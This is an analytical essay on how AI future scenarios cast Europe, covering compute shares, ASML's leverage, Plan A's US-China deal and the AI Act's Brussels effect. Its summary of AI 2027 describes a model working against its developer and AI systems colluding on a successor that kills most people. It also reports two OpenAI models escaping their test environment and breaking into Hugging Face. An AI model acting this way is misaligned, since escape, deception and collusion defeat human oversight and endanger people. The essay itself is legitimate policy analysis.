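# Europe's role in AI future scenarios: regulator, bystander or contender

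## How a scenario gives Europe a role, and where Europe stands

Scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are stories about how the technology could develop over the coming years and affect economies, armies and governments. Researchers at think tanks, universities and AI companies write them, mostly for policymakers. The United States and China usually have the main roles, because companies in those two countries build nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Europe's role varies more. In some scenarios it writes the rules for everyone else, while others barely mention it. Several European groups have recently written their own scenarios and plans, in which Europe falls behind, builds frontier models, allies itself with the United States or mediates between the two powers.

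### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a detailed story written to explore a possibility or to persuade. Its authors need not think it the most likely outcome, whereas a forecast is a claim about how likely something is and can later be scored for accuracy. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes its AI scenarios as "not predictive".

If a scenario has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent (0.8^10). Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told. It is therefore fairer to test a scenario on its assumptions, one at a time, than on whether the whole plot came true.

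Many texts mix the two. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) places the plausible arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, between 2030 and 2040 "or potentially earlier". This forecast is loose and hard to score because it comes without a probability. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, contains a much more precise forecast that anyone can check in 2028, which is that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts (MW) in the second quarter of that year.

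*Europe 2031*, by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, combines a story with a forecast. The story retells real events up to June 2026 through two fictional characters, then invents the next five years. A separate page, the *Compute Forecast*, gives numerical estimates for compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run AI. These estimates could be accurate even if none of the invented events happen.

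*What 2026 Looks Like*, which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and *Europe 2031* each follow a single chain of events from the present to an ending. This form shows clearly how one event leads to another but makes it hard to tell which events matter most, since the reader sees only one version of each.

A set of contrasting futures covers more possibilities but loses some of that continuity. The Centre for Future Generations built its set by morphological analysis, a method that lists the open questions about the future and combines their possible answers. The team began with 25 parameters and kept nine that mattered for policy and had as little causal overlap as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether one developer is a year ahead of all its competitors. The nine questions allow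 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers, and grouped the rest into about ten types. For instance, it discarded an arms race without automated AI research because it doubted that governments would treat AI as a national security priority without the rapid gains such research would bring. Deciding which combinations to discard took the most judgement, and the Centre concedes that people differ over what is plausible.

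Backcasting starts from a desired future and works back to the steps that would lead there. The *Compute Forecast* uses the method briefly when it calculates that, to triple its share of world compute by 2031, Europe would have to decide in 2026, because large data centres take years to build. Backcasting does not imply that the desired future is likely. Its weak point tends to be the first step, because somebody has to take it for reasons that already exist today.

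### How authors arrive at a role for Europe

Europe's role in a scenario depends on choices that writers may make before they have thought about Europe at all. One is which actors to name and give decisions to. Two of the Centre for Future Generations' nine parameters cover how narrow the United States' lead over China is and whether their rivalry escalates into huge state projects. The EU appears in one parameter, as a necessary party to a treaty restricting the most powerful models. European citizens appear in a discarded parameter about public backlash, and no parameter names Europe's chipmaking machinery. The finished stories can still give Europe plenty to do, but the futures differ mostly because of what happens in Washington, in Beijing and in the AI laboratories.

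Juijn and colleagues put Europeans at the centre of their scenario but give them little power. Their main character, Caroline Dubois, is a young official at the European Commission, the EU's executive. She foresees nearly everything that happens but has no part in the decisions, and at the climax she is sitting two doors away from the room where European leaders are negotiating. If the story had followed the German chancellor instead, the same events would have read as a series of decisions that could have gone differently.

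The way a scenario divides the world's compute further limits the roles Europe can play. If Europe has a twentieth of the supply, it can hardly train the leading model later in the story unless a discovery makes compute matter less.

Faster AI progress can weaken Europe's position even if its delay behind the leader stays the same. In *Europe 2031*, an invented European company, Helios, stays about eighteen months behind the American leader. That delay was one generation of models in 2023, but by January 2028 in the story it is many, so the gap in what the models can do has grown. Fast progress also leaves institutions behind, because budgets, laws and grid connections still take years. With slower progress, a Europe with the same companies and laws would have time to copy, buy or regulate.

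Europe's role also depends on who controls access to the best models. Anyone with enough chips can download and run open-weight models without permission, but if the best models run only on American companies' servers, and Washington can tell those companies whom to serve, Europe could lose access. In Juijn and colleagues' scenario, the United States and China both restrict open releases in June 2027, and much of Europe's later trouble depends on that step. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which anyone can download very capable models and few people abuse them. It didn't consider such futures improbable, but thought that policymakers had more to learn from the ones where abuse is widespread. That choice is reasonable in a study of risk, but it excludes one of the few kinds of future in which Europe could use frontier AI without building it or asking for access.

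Different answers to these questions give Europe five recurring roles. *Europe 2031* includes an example of each across its plot and epilogue.

| Role | What it means for Europe | Example from the story |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | It shapes AI mainly by setting rules that others follow. | The Commission charges an American company with failing to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. |
| Bystander | Decisions that it cannot influence affect it. | Washington caps the AI services that most European countries can buy, and French and German ministers fail to win better terms. |
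| Contender | It builds frontier models itself, alone or in a joint project. | France invests €15 billion in Helios to keep the company in the race. |
| Partner | It secures access to frontier AI through an alliance, usually with the United States. | Britain finds it easier to make its own AI deals with Washington because it has left the EU. |
| Broker | It mediates between the United States and China or gathers other states behind limits on AI. | Looking back from 2034, Caroline thinks that a Europe with bargaining power might have got the two powers to slow down, or at least to talk. |

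Europe can change roles within a single text, as it does in this one. The contender role requires compute, while the regulator, partner and broker roles depend more on leverage, the ability to win concessions from another actor by threatening to withhold something that actor needs. Europe has little compute but one unusually strong possible source of leverage.

### Europe's position in late 2026

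Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and the United States about 80 per cent, according to Juijn and colleagues' figures for June 2026. Negele and colleagues also put Europe's share at 5 per cent in December 2025, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Daan Juijn and Michiel Bakker worked on both texts. The *Compute Forecast* presents the 5 per cent as an assumption, down from the 6 to 7 per cent that analysts reported for early 2025. It also refers to a database of known and announced European AI data centres of at least 10 MW, which suggests a total capacity of around 2 gigawatts (GW) by the end of 2026.

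Judging by those 2 GW, 5 per cent may already be too high. The same forecast puts world capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and current growth at around 2.2-fold a year. At that rate the world would have about 66 GW by the end of the year, and Europe's share would be 3 per cent. The database may miss sites, as its compilers acknowledge, so the evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than 3 to 5 per cent.

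The American figure has more independent support. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, with Germany and France marginal. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That leaves about 18 per cent for Europe, the Gulf states, Japan, India and everyone else together. The American share is growing, and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the study, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch's 72 per cent covers several years of chip supply, so it need not match the 80 per cent that Juijn's team gives for a single point in time.

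Hosting compute is also different from owning it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies run data centres in many countries. In *AI supply chain country report*, a University of Cambridge study, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where it produces or operates, and stress that neither connection is enough to establish government control. The US government may have as much control over some of Europe's 5 per cent as any European government does.

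The gap is wider for single sites. Juijn and colleagues give 1,250 MW for the largest AI supercomputer in the United States in June 2026 and 83 MW for the largest in Europe, a ratio of fifteen to one. Epoch AI's figures for the American sites are lower. In its September ranking, Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, was first with 946 MW. In its 6 November update, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is first with about 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 is second, still at 946 MW.

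The two sources most likely disagree because they measure different things. Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, which excludes cooling and other equipment. To estimate a facility's total power, Epoch multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, and by 1.4 for others, unless it knows more about the site. This raises New Carlisle's 1,037 MW to 1,244 MW, close to the 1,250 MW in *Europe 2031*. The match could still be a coincidence, since *Europe 2031* names neither the site nor the measure, and its figure is five months older. Epoch's estimates are also rough, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. In November, Epoch still called Colossus 2 the world's largest site by computing capacity, as opposed to electric power.

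Europe's 83 MW looks small on any of these measures; it is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's IT power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Companies have announced bigger European sites. The cloud company Nebius plans 240 MW near Lille and a data centre at Lappeenranta in Finland that should open in 2027, Euronews (2026) reported. The EU also wants publicly backed "gigafactories" for AI. Europe lacks very large sites full of AI chips, although its data centres as a whole had about 14,800 MW of power available in 2025, according to Euronews. That is several times what the continent has for AI. Models from European developers, including France's Mistral, trailed the best models by 6 to 12 months in a December 2025 assessment by Negele and colleagues.

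Europe's strongest asset lies further up the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Chipmakers build up a circuit in layers. For each layer, they coat a silicon wafer with light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it, then develop and etch the pattern. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. ASML's machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which they generate by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. TSMC in Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), depends on these machines.

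How much leverage this gives Europe is open to dispute. If ASML stopped deliveries, chip production would grow more slowly over the following years, but factories could keep using their existing machines as long as spare parts and maintenance lasted. If American companies cut off their models, European customers would notice the same day. Juijn and colleagues base the ending of their scenario on this difference in timing. In it, the United States has access to enough machines by 2031 to do without ASML for longer than Europe can do without frontier AI. They also point out that ASML's products contain American technology, which gives Washington a legal route to control their export. Negele and colleagues likewise conclude that Europe's main levers give it limited influence.

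The Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, so the EU cannot simply use the company as its own bargaining chip. Other assets lie outside the 27-member EU, which does not include Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland, Ukraine or most of the western Balkans. Norway applies much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area but has no vote on it, while Britain and Switzerland make their own. The *Compute Forecast* finds most of Europe's present AI compute in the Nordic countries, so a count for Europe can include Norwegian sites that a count for the EU would leave out. The difference could be large, since Tech.eu's *OpenAI launches first European data centre in Narvik, Norway* (2025) gives that planned site an eventual capacity of up to 520 MW, six times that of the largest European site in June 2026. Switzerland's strength lies in its companies. Liu and Turobov link firms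 headquartered there to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory to only one.

Membership can also affect who gets access to a new model. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because the model was good at finding software flaws, but it invited Britain's AI Security Institute to test it. According to Juijn and colleagues, no EU government had access at that point.

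## Europe as bystander: AI 2027 and AI 2040

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), Europe is shut out for most of the story because the leading AI company keeps its best model for internal use and so decides which governments hear about it. The scenario, published by Kokotajlo's forecasting team, the AI Futures Project, follows this fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December 2027 in one ending and April 2028 in the other. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, put the scenario's readership in the millions and count the US vice president, JD Vance, among its readers.

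*AI 2027* is intended as an accurate forecast, and it recommends neither of its endings. When it was published in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. It mentions Europe in only a handful of sentences.

### What Europeans do in *AI 2027*

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a new model in January 2027, Agent-2, that triples the pace of its algorithmic progress, and the company chooses not to release it. About 200 of its researchers and 50 American officials know what the model can do, as do Chinese spies, who steal it in February. Allied governments know less than China's does. AI 2027 says that in May "America's foreign allies are out of the loop."

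In AI 2027, OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the company counts only external release as deployment, so the agreement doesn't cover models used solely inside OpenBrain. A footnote adds that the EU is "similarly behind the curve" because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there. Any rule that takes effect only when a product reaches the market would have the same gap. In reality, Britain has fared better so far, at least with Claude Mythos.

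By August the White House fears a confrontation with China. To build goodwill, it shares useful information with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and gives them limited access to some isolated copies of the next model, Agent-3. Britain is the only European member. AI 2027 doesn't mention a similar offer to France, Germany or the EU institutions.

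In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo in which OpenBrain's safety researchers warn that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Allied governments realise that the Americans have been showing them obsolete models. European leaders publicly accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. This is the most that Europeans do in the scenario, and it briefly brings them close to the broker role.

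A committee of OpenBrain managers and US government representatives then decides whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI 2027 doesn't mention Europe by name after that. In November, China offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause treaty. The president rejects the offer because OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning. Europe and China both want a pause at this point, but that doesn't change the outcome. The American and Chinese AI systems later agree on a joint successor, which kills almost everyone in 2030.

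In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, so whether Europeans survive depends on two members changing their votes. AI 2027 attributes the vote to public pressure and the members' own fears, and does not mention the European summits. In February 2028 some European leaders call for an independent AI effort, but their capabilities "continue to be insufficient". The United States and China make a treaty that summer with no third party. By 2030 countries are joining a world government "under United Nations branding but obvious U.S. control".

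Europeans probably live well in this second future, though they have no part in the decisions that produce it. Poverty disappears, and OpenBrain's AI intends to fill space with colonies of "Americans and their allies".

### Compute, secrecy and speed

Compute is the easiest of Europe's weaknesses to measure. In the AI 2027 scenario, American companies hold 70 per cent of the world's AI compute in August 2027, including OpenBrain's 20 per cent, and China holds 10 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent, as much as OpenBrain has alone, is divided among all other countries, including those in Europe, the Gulf states, Japan, South Korea and India.

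In practice they could pool only some of it. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that even the US government could easily pool just 50 of the 70 per cent, because the remainder sits in small clusters, runs critical applications or would be too hard to secure. If the same five sevenths applied elsewhere, the rest of the world could pool about 14 per cent. Europe alone, which hosts about 5 per cent today, could pool about 3.6 per cent. In the slowdown ending, the president negotiates a deal that gives OpenBrain most of the compute of its five closest American rivals. This raises its share to 50 per cent, about fourteen times what Europe could pool.

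In AI 2027, China has twice Europe's share of compute, puts almost all of it behind one national project and has a stolen copy of Agent-2, yet in August it still progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace. A European project starting the following February would have less compute and no stolen model, so "insufficient" is a fair conclusion from the scenario's other assumptions.

Those assumptions have some weaknesses. The main text gives the 70 per cent to American companies, while a footnote gives it to the United States as a whole, and the two shares can differ a lot. A panel of statistics for 2026 also puts 33 of the world's 38 GW of AI power, or 87 per cent, in the United States, which leaves very little for Europe after China's share. The split for August 2027 looks more plausible, since it is close to Epoch AI's recent estimates.

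A government also has to know about a model before it can bargain over it, and in AI 2027 most European governments learn about Agent-4 from a newspaper. By then they have almost no time to respond. In June, OpenBrain makes about as much algorithmic progress every month as human researchers without AI would make in a year, and by September it does so every week. If European leaders took six weeks to prepare a summit, OpenBrain could make six more years of progress in that time, unless it hit a technical limit first. Passing a law or building a data centre would take far longer.

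The same speed explains why ASML appears nowhere in the story. If the Netherlands stopped delivering EUV machines in October 2027, the effect would come far too late. Taiwan could do damage sooner, because TSMC supplies more than 80 per cent of American AI chips in the scenario, but it too could only stop new deliveries. AI 2027 says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower. If that progress took five years, a shortage of machines would begin to slow chip production, and leaving the Netherlands out of the story would be much harder to justify.

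### A plan for two governments

In *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), governments slow AI down on purpose. The AI Futures Project published this second scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, describing "what we think should happen, not what will happen". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

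Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and helped write Plan A, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips. They also locate the existing chips (Alexander estimates they could find 98.5 per cent) and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. Companies continue to train models there, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate.

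In the mid-2030s the two countries pause AI development when their models are about as capable as the best human minds. They spend years using these models to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the verification might add only 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

Europe would be much better off under the *AI 2040* plan than in *AI 2027*. Its governments would know what the leading laboratories were doing and have a decade to respond. Buteau notes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that the plan also lets many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier. Mistral could plausibly be one of them if a common limit held the leaders back.

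It is less clear how much say Europe would have over the deal. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the recommended deal is "between all major world powers", but the United States and China are the countries meant to agree on the slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, write that the agreement would begin with those two and ultimately include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing. The Netherlands would qualify through ASML, and Germany through the companies that make parts for ASML's machines. An EU country with neither chip suppliers nor a large AI programme might not qualify.

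Alexander gives other countries a smaller part, and he stresses that the essay contains only his own opinions. He writes that the two powers at some point bring in the rest as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". These countries follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Alexander adds that this "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI. He says all the important chip companies are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes".

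*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. Thomas Larsen, the first-named author of Plan A, used to do research at MIRI, so the groups behind the two proposals are not entirely independent.

### Could the two powers leave Europe out?

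*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* have a good argument for their choice of actors. A scenario that aims to be accurate should give the decisions to states that can carry them out, and few can. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technologies. Negele and colleagues find Europe's leverage limited even though they write from a European point of view. Including more governments would also require more assumptions. The AI Futures Project invited others to write their own versions, and Juijn and colleagues later used *AI 2027* as a model for a European one.

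This argument works better for a forecast than for a plan, because a plan needs the cooperation of everyone who could spoil it, even countries that a forecast could ignore. Dave Friedman objects to Plan A on the grounds that the Netherlands, the EU, Taiwan and others would bargain over the deal.

His objection fits Plan A's own rule that only the United States is unusually wise, while everyone else, as Alexander puts it, will "behave naturally, including trying to thwart America when incentivized to do so". The team put a lot of work into showing why China would agree. They also need to explain why the Dutch government would follow instructions without asking for anything.

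It is also hard to call other countries unnecessary on the plan's own numbers. Alexander assumes that China would cheat by hiding 1.5 per cent of its compute, and that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from those chips. If China has 10 per cent of the world's compute, the hidden chips would be 0.15 per cent of the world total. Europe's 3 to 5 per cent is at least twenty times as much. American companies own part of that, and the US government could bring their sites into the deal. But even if they owned four fifths of it, the rest would be at least four times what China hid.

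The number of countries that could break the deal would increase every year. Alexander himself warns that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous model that once needed a data centre the size of a city might later need only a university's hardware.

The United States and China therefore need European countries to comply, but may not need to give them a vote. They could refuse chips to any country that did not join, and most countries would probably give in. The Netherlands is the best test of this because it can withhold something in return.

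Its record so far mostly supports Alexander. Washington pressed the Dutch government to stop exports of high-end lithography machines to China, according to *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. The Dutch complied despite ASML's objections. Washington then tried to extend the controls to the machines' components, which would have affected the German companies Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF.

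In December 2025 the United States announced Pax Silica, an alliance it leads on supply chains for AI and chips. The Netherlands did not sign at first. The news service Science Business could not tell whether the Americans had excluded the EU or the EU had refused to join, in *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. The Dutch have since joined, but their dispute with Washington over ASML continues, Tom's Hardware reports in *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win*.

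None of these accounts mentions the Dutch winning a large concession by using ASML. Juijn and colleagues expect this to continue. In their scenario, the Dutch yield again in 2028, this time over older machines, while other EU countries offer little support and Europe gets nothing in return. Joint pressure from Washington and Beijing would be even harder to resist.

The Netherlands would have more to bargain with under Plan A than it has had so far. The plan requires control over new chips for more than a decade, and chipmakers would depend on ASML throughout. Inspectors would probably also want ASML's delivery and service records to check for undeclared factories. A Dutch refusal would come too late to matter in *AI 2027*, but it could do real harm over fourteen years. Taiwan could do harm faster, since the supply of new chips would stop as soon as TSMC did, and Taiwan would have more to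 fear than the Netherlands from any agreement between Washington and Beijing.

The Dutch might have reasons to support the deal, too. ASML opposed the export restrictions, and an agreement between the two powers could reopen part of the Chinese market. Bargaining therefore seems more likely to change the terms than to stop the whole plan. Alexander already offers other countries much of what they would probably ask for, including access to the models and a share of the income, but he doesn't offer them a real vote.

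The value of that vote would depend on rules that are still vague. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique on the LessWrong forum, criticises how the Consortium, Plan A's name for the members of the agreement, would make decisions. Members' influence would depend on their bargaining power, and the critic sees little reason to expect wise decisions from that. The critic also finds no procedure for settling a disagreement before the two powers start destroying each other's most valuable AI investments. European governments would want such a procedure, since their data centres would be under the same regime. If bargaining power does decide the votes, Europe's influence would depend largely on how long the world's chipmakers could manage without ASML.

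## Europe as rule-maker: the Brussels effect and its record

Foreign AI companies want European customers, and the EU sets the conditions for selling to them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), she argued that the EU can export its rules without international institutions or other countries' cooperation.

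### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (Columbia Law School) distinguishes the Brussels effect, which works through the market, from treaties, which governments agree to, and coercion, which relies on sanctions. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to follow EU rules there, and may then find it cheaper to follow them everywhere.

The Brussels effect depends on five conditions. The EU needs a market so large that companies would rather comply than leave. It needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the staff and powers to enforce them. It also needs the political will to set stricter rules than other countries, since otherwise companies would have nothing new to adopt. The rules must apply to something inelastic, meaning something that cannot easily move out of the EU's reach, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally,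 the product must be hard to divide, so that making a separate version for Europe costs more than making one version for everyone.

In the Global Finance interview *How the European Union Rules the World*, Bradford traced the EU's strength to its market of more than 500 million fairly wealthy consumers, which few companies can afford to abandon. The number is now nearer 450 million because Britain has left.

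Lawyers call it a de facto Brussels effect when companies voluntarily apply EU rules in other countries, and a de jure one when other governments write similar rules into their own law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2018, had both effects. By one count, 58 per cent of popular websites gave American users two of its main rights, to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. Japan, Argentina, New Zealand and three other countries adopted similar rules.

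The first effect can lead to the second. A company that already follows EU rules at home has a reason to lobby for a national law that puts the same costs on its local competitors. But this seems to be rare. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, who collected these examples, found only one EU rule for which researchers had shown this happening, a scheme for environmental audits.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted for AI

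In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked whether the AI Act would spread in the same way. They worked from the European Commission's April 2021 draft and published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

In their model, a company that has decided to stay in the EU chooses between selling its EU version everywhere and making a second version for the rest of the world. It sells one version everywhere if

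R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is what the EU version would earn outside the EU, and V₁ is the running cost of complying there. R₂ and V₂ are the same amounts for a separate version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. F appears on only one side because the model assumes that a product that meets EU rules also meets other countries' rules.

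Suppose that a separate version would earn $300 million more outside Europe after running costs, and that F is zero. If complying with EU rules meant training a second model for $1 billion, the company would sell the EU version everywhere. If it meant only adding a filter that costs $5 million to maintain, the company would use the filter only in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung call the more expensive kind of split "early forking", because the two versions diverge early in development.

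Their predictions therefore differ from one provision to the next.

| Provision in the 2021 draft | Will companies apply it worldwide? | Will governments copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Perhaps, if it covers recommendation algorithms and they need deep changes | Unclear |
| Bans on social scoring and on live facial recognition by police | Likely not, because they mainly concern governments | Unclear |
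| High-risk AI in medical devices, toys and machinery | Likely, if the requirements are new | Possibly, for all high-risk requirements |
| High-risk AI in infrastructure, education, credit and policing | Likely not, because these markets are regional | As above |
| High-risk AI for hiring and managing workers | Plausibly | As above |
| High-risk AI for remote biometric identification and legal work | Perhaps | As above |
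| General-purpose models | Likely for some, if the law covers them or compliance requires early forking | As above |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | Likely for some | Unclear, since California already had a similar law |

Siegmann and Anderljung gave no probabilities and called their conclusions tentative. Their confidence also varies within the paper, so a reader could score two of their predictions as right or wrong depending on the passage. In the summary, they include some worker-management systems among the cases where a worldwide effect is "particularly likely", but in the detailed discussion they write "We are unsure". They describe the effect of the duty to disclose AI as "likely for some" in one place and "very weak" in another.

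They were more definite about countries, expecting the EU to have more influence than Washington or Beijing and small trading partners to be the most likely to copy its law. They thought China was more likely to copy it than the United States, where they expected more from California than from Congress. They thought the most important result might be that the law's high-risk requirements became the standard for responsible AI development everywhere.

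### Do the conditions hold for a frontier model?

The EU market is probably large enough that AI developers would rather comply with EU rules than leave. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that it makes up 15 per cent or more of the world's AI market. But a company with too few chips to serve all its customers would lose less by leaving, since it could sell the same computing time elsewhere.

EU rules are also stricter than American federal law, which has no comparable general duties for frontier models. The EU's capacity to enforce them is harder to defend. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers. The larger European data protection authorities have hundreds.

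Bradford's condition about inelastic targets holds for consumers, because Europeans will not emigrate to use a better chatbot. It holds less well for businesses, which can put new factories or research teams elsewhere. Unlike makers of toys or chemicals, suppliers of frontier models would also gain power over the regulator if there were only two or three of them and Europe's hospitals, banks and armies depended on their models. In "Silicon Blackmail", one of the Centre for Future Generations' scenario endings, companies force the EU to weaken its rules.

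Whether a company can offer a separate European version of a frontier model depends on what the rule requires. Companies can easily limit superficial changes to Europe. When European rules on driver assistance changed, Tesla used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions there and did not change its cars elsewhere. An AI company can likewise add a notice, switch off a feature or filter answers for users with European internet addresses. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of identifying those users to be low.

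If a rule on training data made developers remove works whose owners object to their use, a European version of a model could need a second training run. Additional training on a smaller dataset might satisfy some other rules at much lower cost, but Siegmann and Anderljung left open how often it would.

Testing is the hardest requirement to confine to Europe. If a company examines a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe, it has also examined the model it sells in Texas. Protection against theft has to cover every data centre that holds the model, since thieves could steal it from any of them. EU rules on how developers test, document and protect models therefore have a good chance of spreading, while companies can easily apply rules about what users see only in Europe.

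A developer can also withhold a product from Europe. If the product is finished, the company loses only its European sales and can reverse the decision later. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some companies to launch elsewhere first and add Europe once they had paid for compliance. Withholding also limits what the EU can learn or demand, as with the models OpenBrain keeps internal in *AI 2027*.

### The AI Act since 2024

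The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The 2021 draft had no specific duties for general-purpose models, but the final law does, and they have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting EU copyright. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

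A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it that summer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. The code has support even among critics of EU policy, including *Europe 2031*.

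The many signatures are limited evidence of a Brussels effect. They don't show how much any company changed its practice outside Europe. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own safety policies in 2023, well before the code existed. The code may have made those policies harder to drop, and it probably gave companies with weaker ones something to copy.

For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model taken off the market, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 per cent would be €600 million.

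The first test of the EU's AI rules came slightly too early, in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to use its powers more actively.

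The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI providers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Neither account mentions a fine or the Commission removing a model from the market. Four months of enforcement is short for a case of this kind, but frontier companies can release more than one new model in that time.

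### Delays and what they leave untested

The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk AI, which were the subject of most of the 2022 prediction. Stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026. AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028, a year later than before. Five of the eight rows in the table concern high-risk systems or models that could become part of them, and only the prediction about general-purpose models has been tested much.

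National governments are late too. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point for market surveillance, but by March 2026 only eight had reportedly done so. These authorities will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems, so the gap in enforcement could continue after the postponement ends.

Raluca Csernatoni of the think tank Carnegie Europe had warned about this kind of retreat in *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025), arguing that deregulation puts the EU's credibility as a rule-maker for others at risk. The Commission had by then shelved a planned directive on AI liability. Bradford's theory supports the concern, because political will is one of its five conditions, and a foreign government has little reason to copy a law that the EU keeps postponing. However, a delay could help if it produced clearer standards and cheaper compliance,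 since companies would then have less reason to keep their European versions separate.

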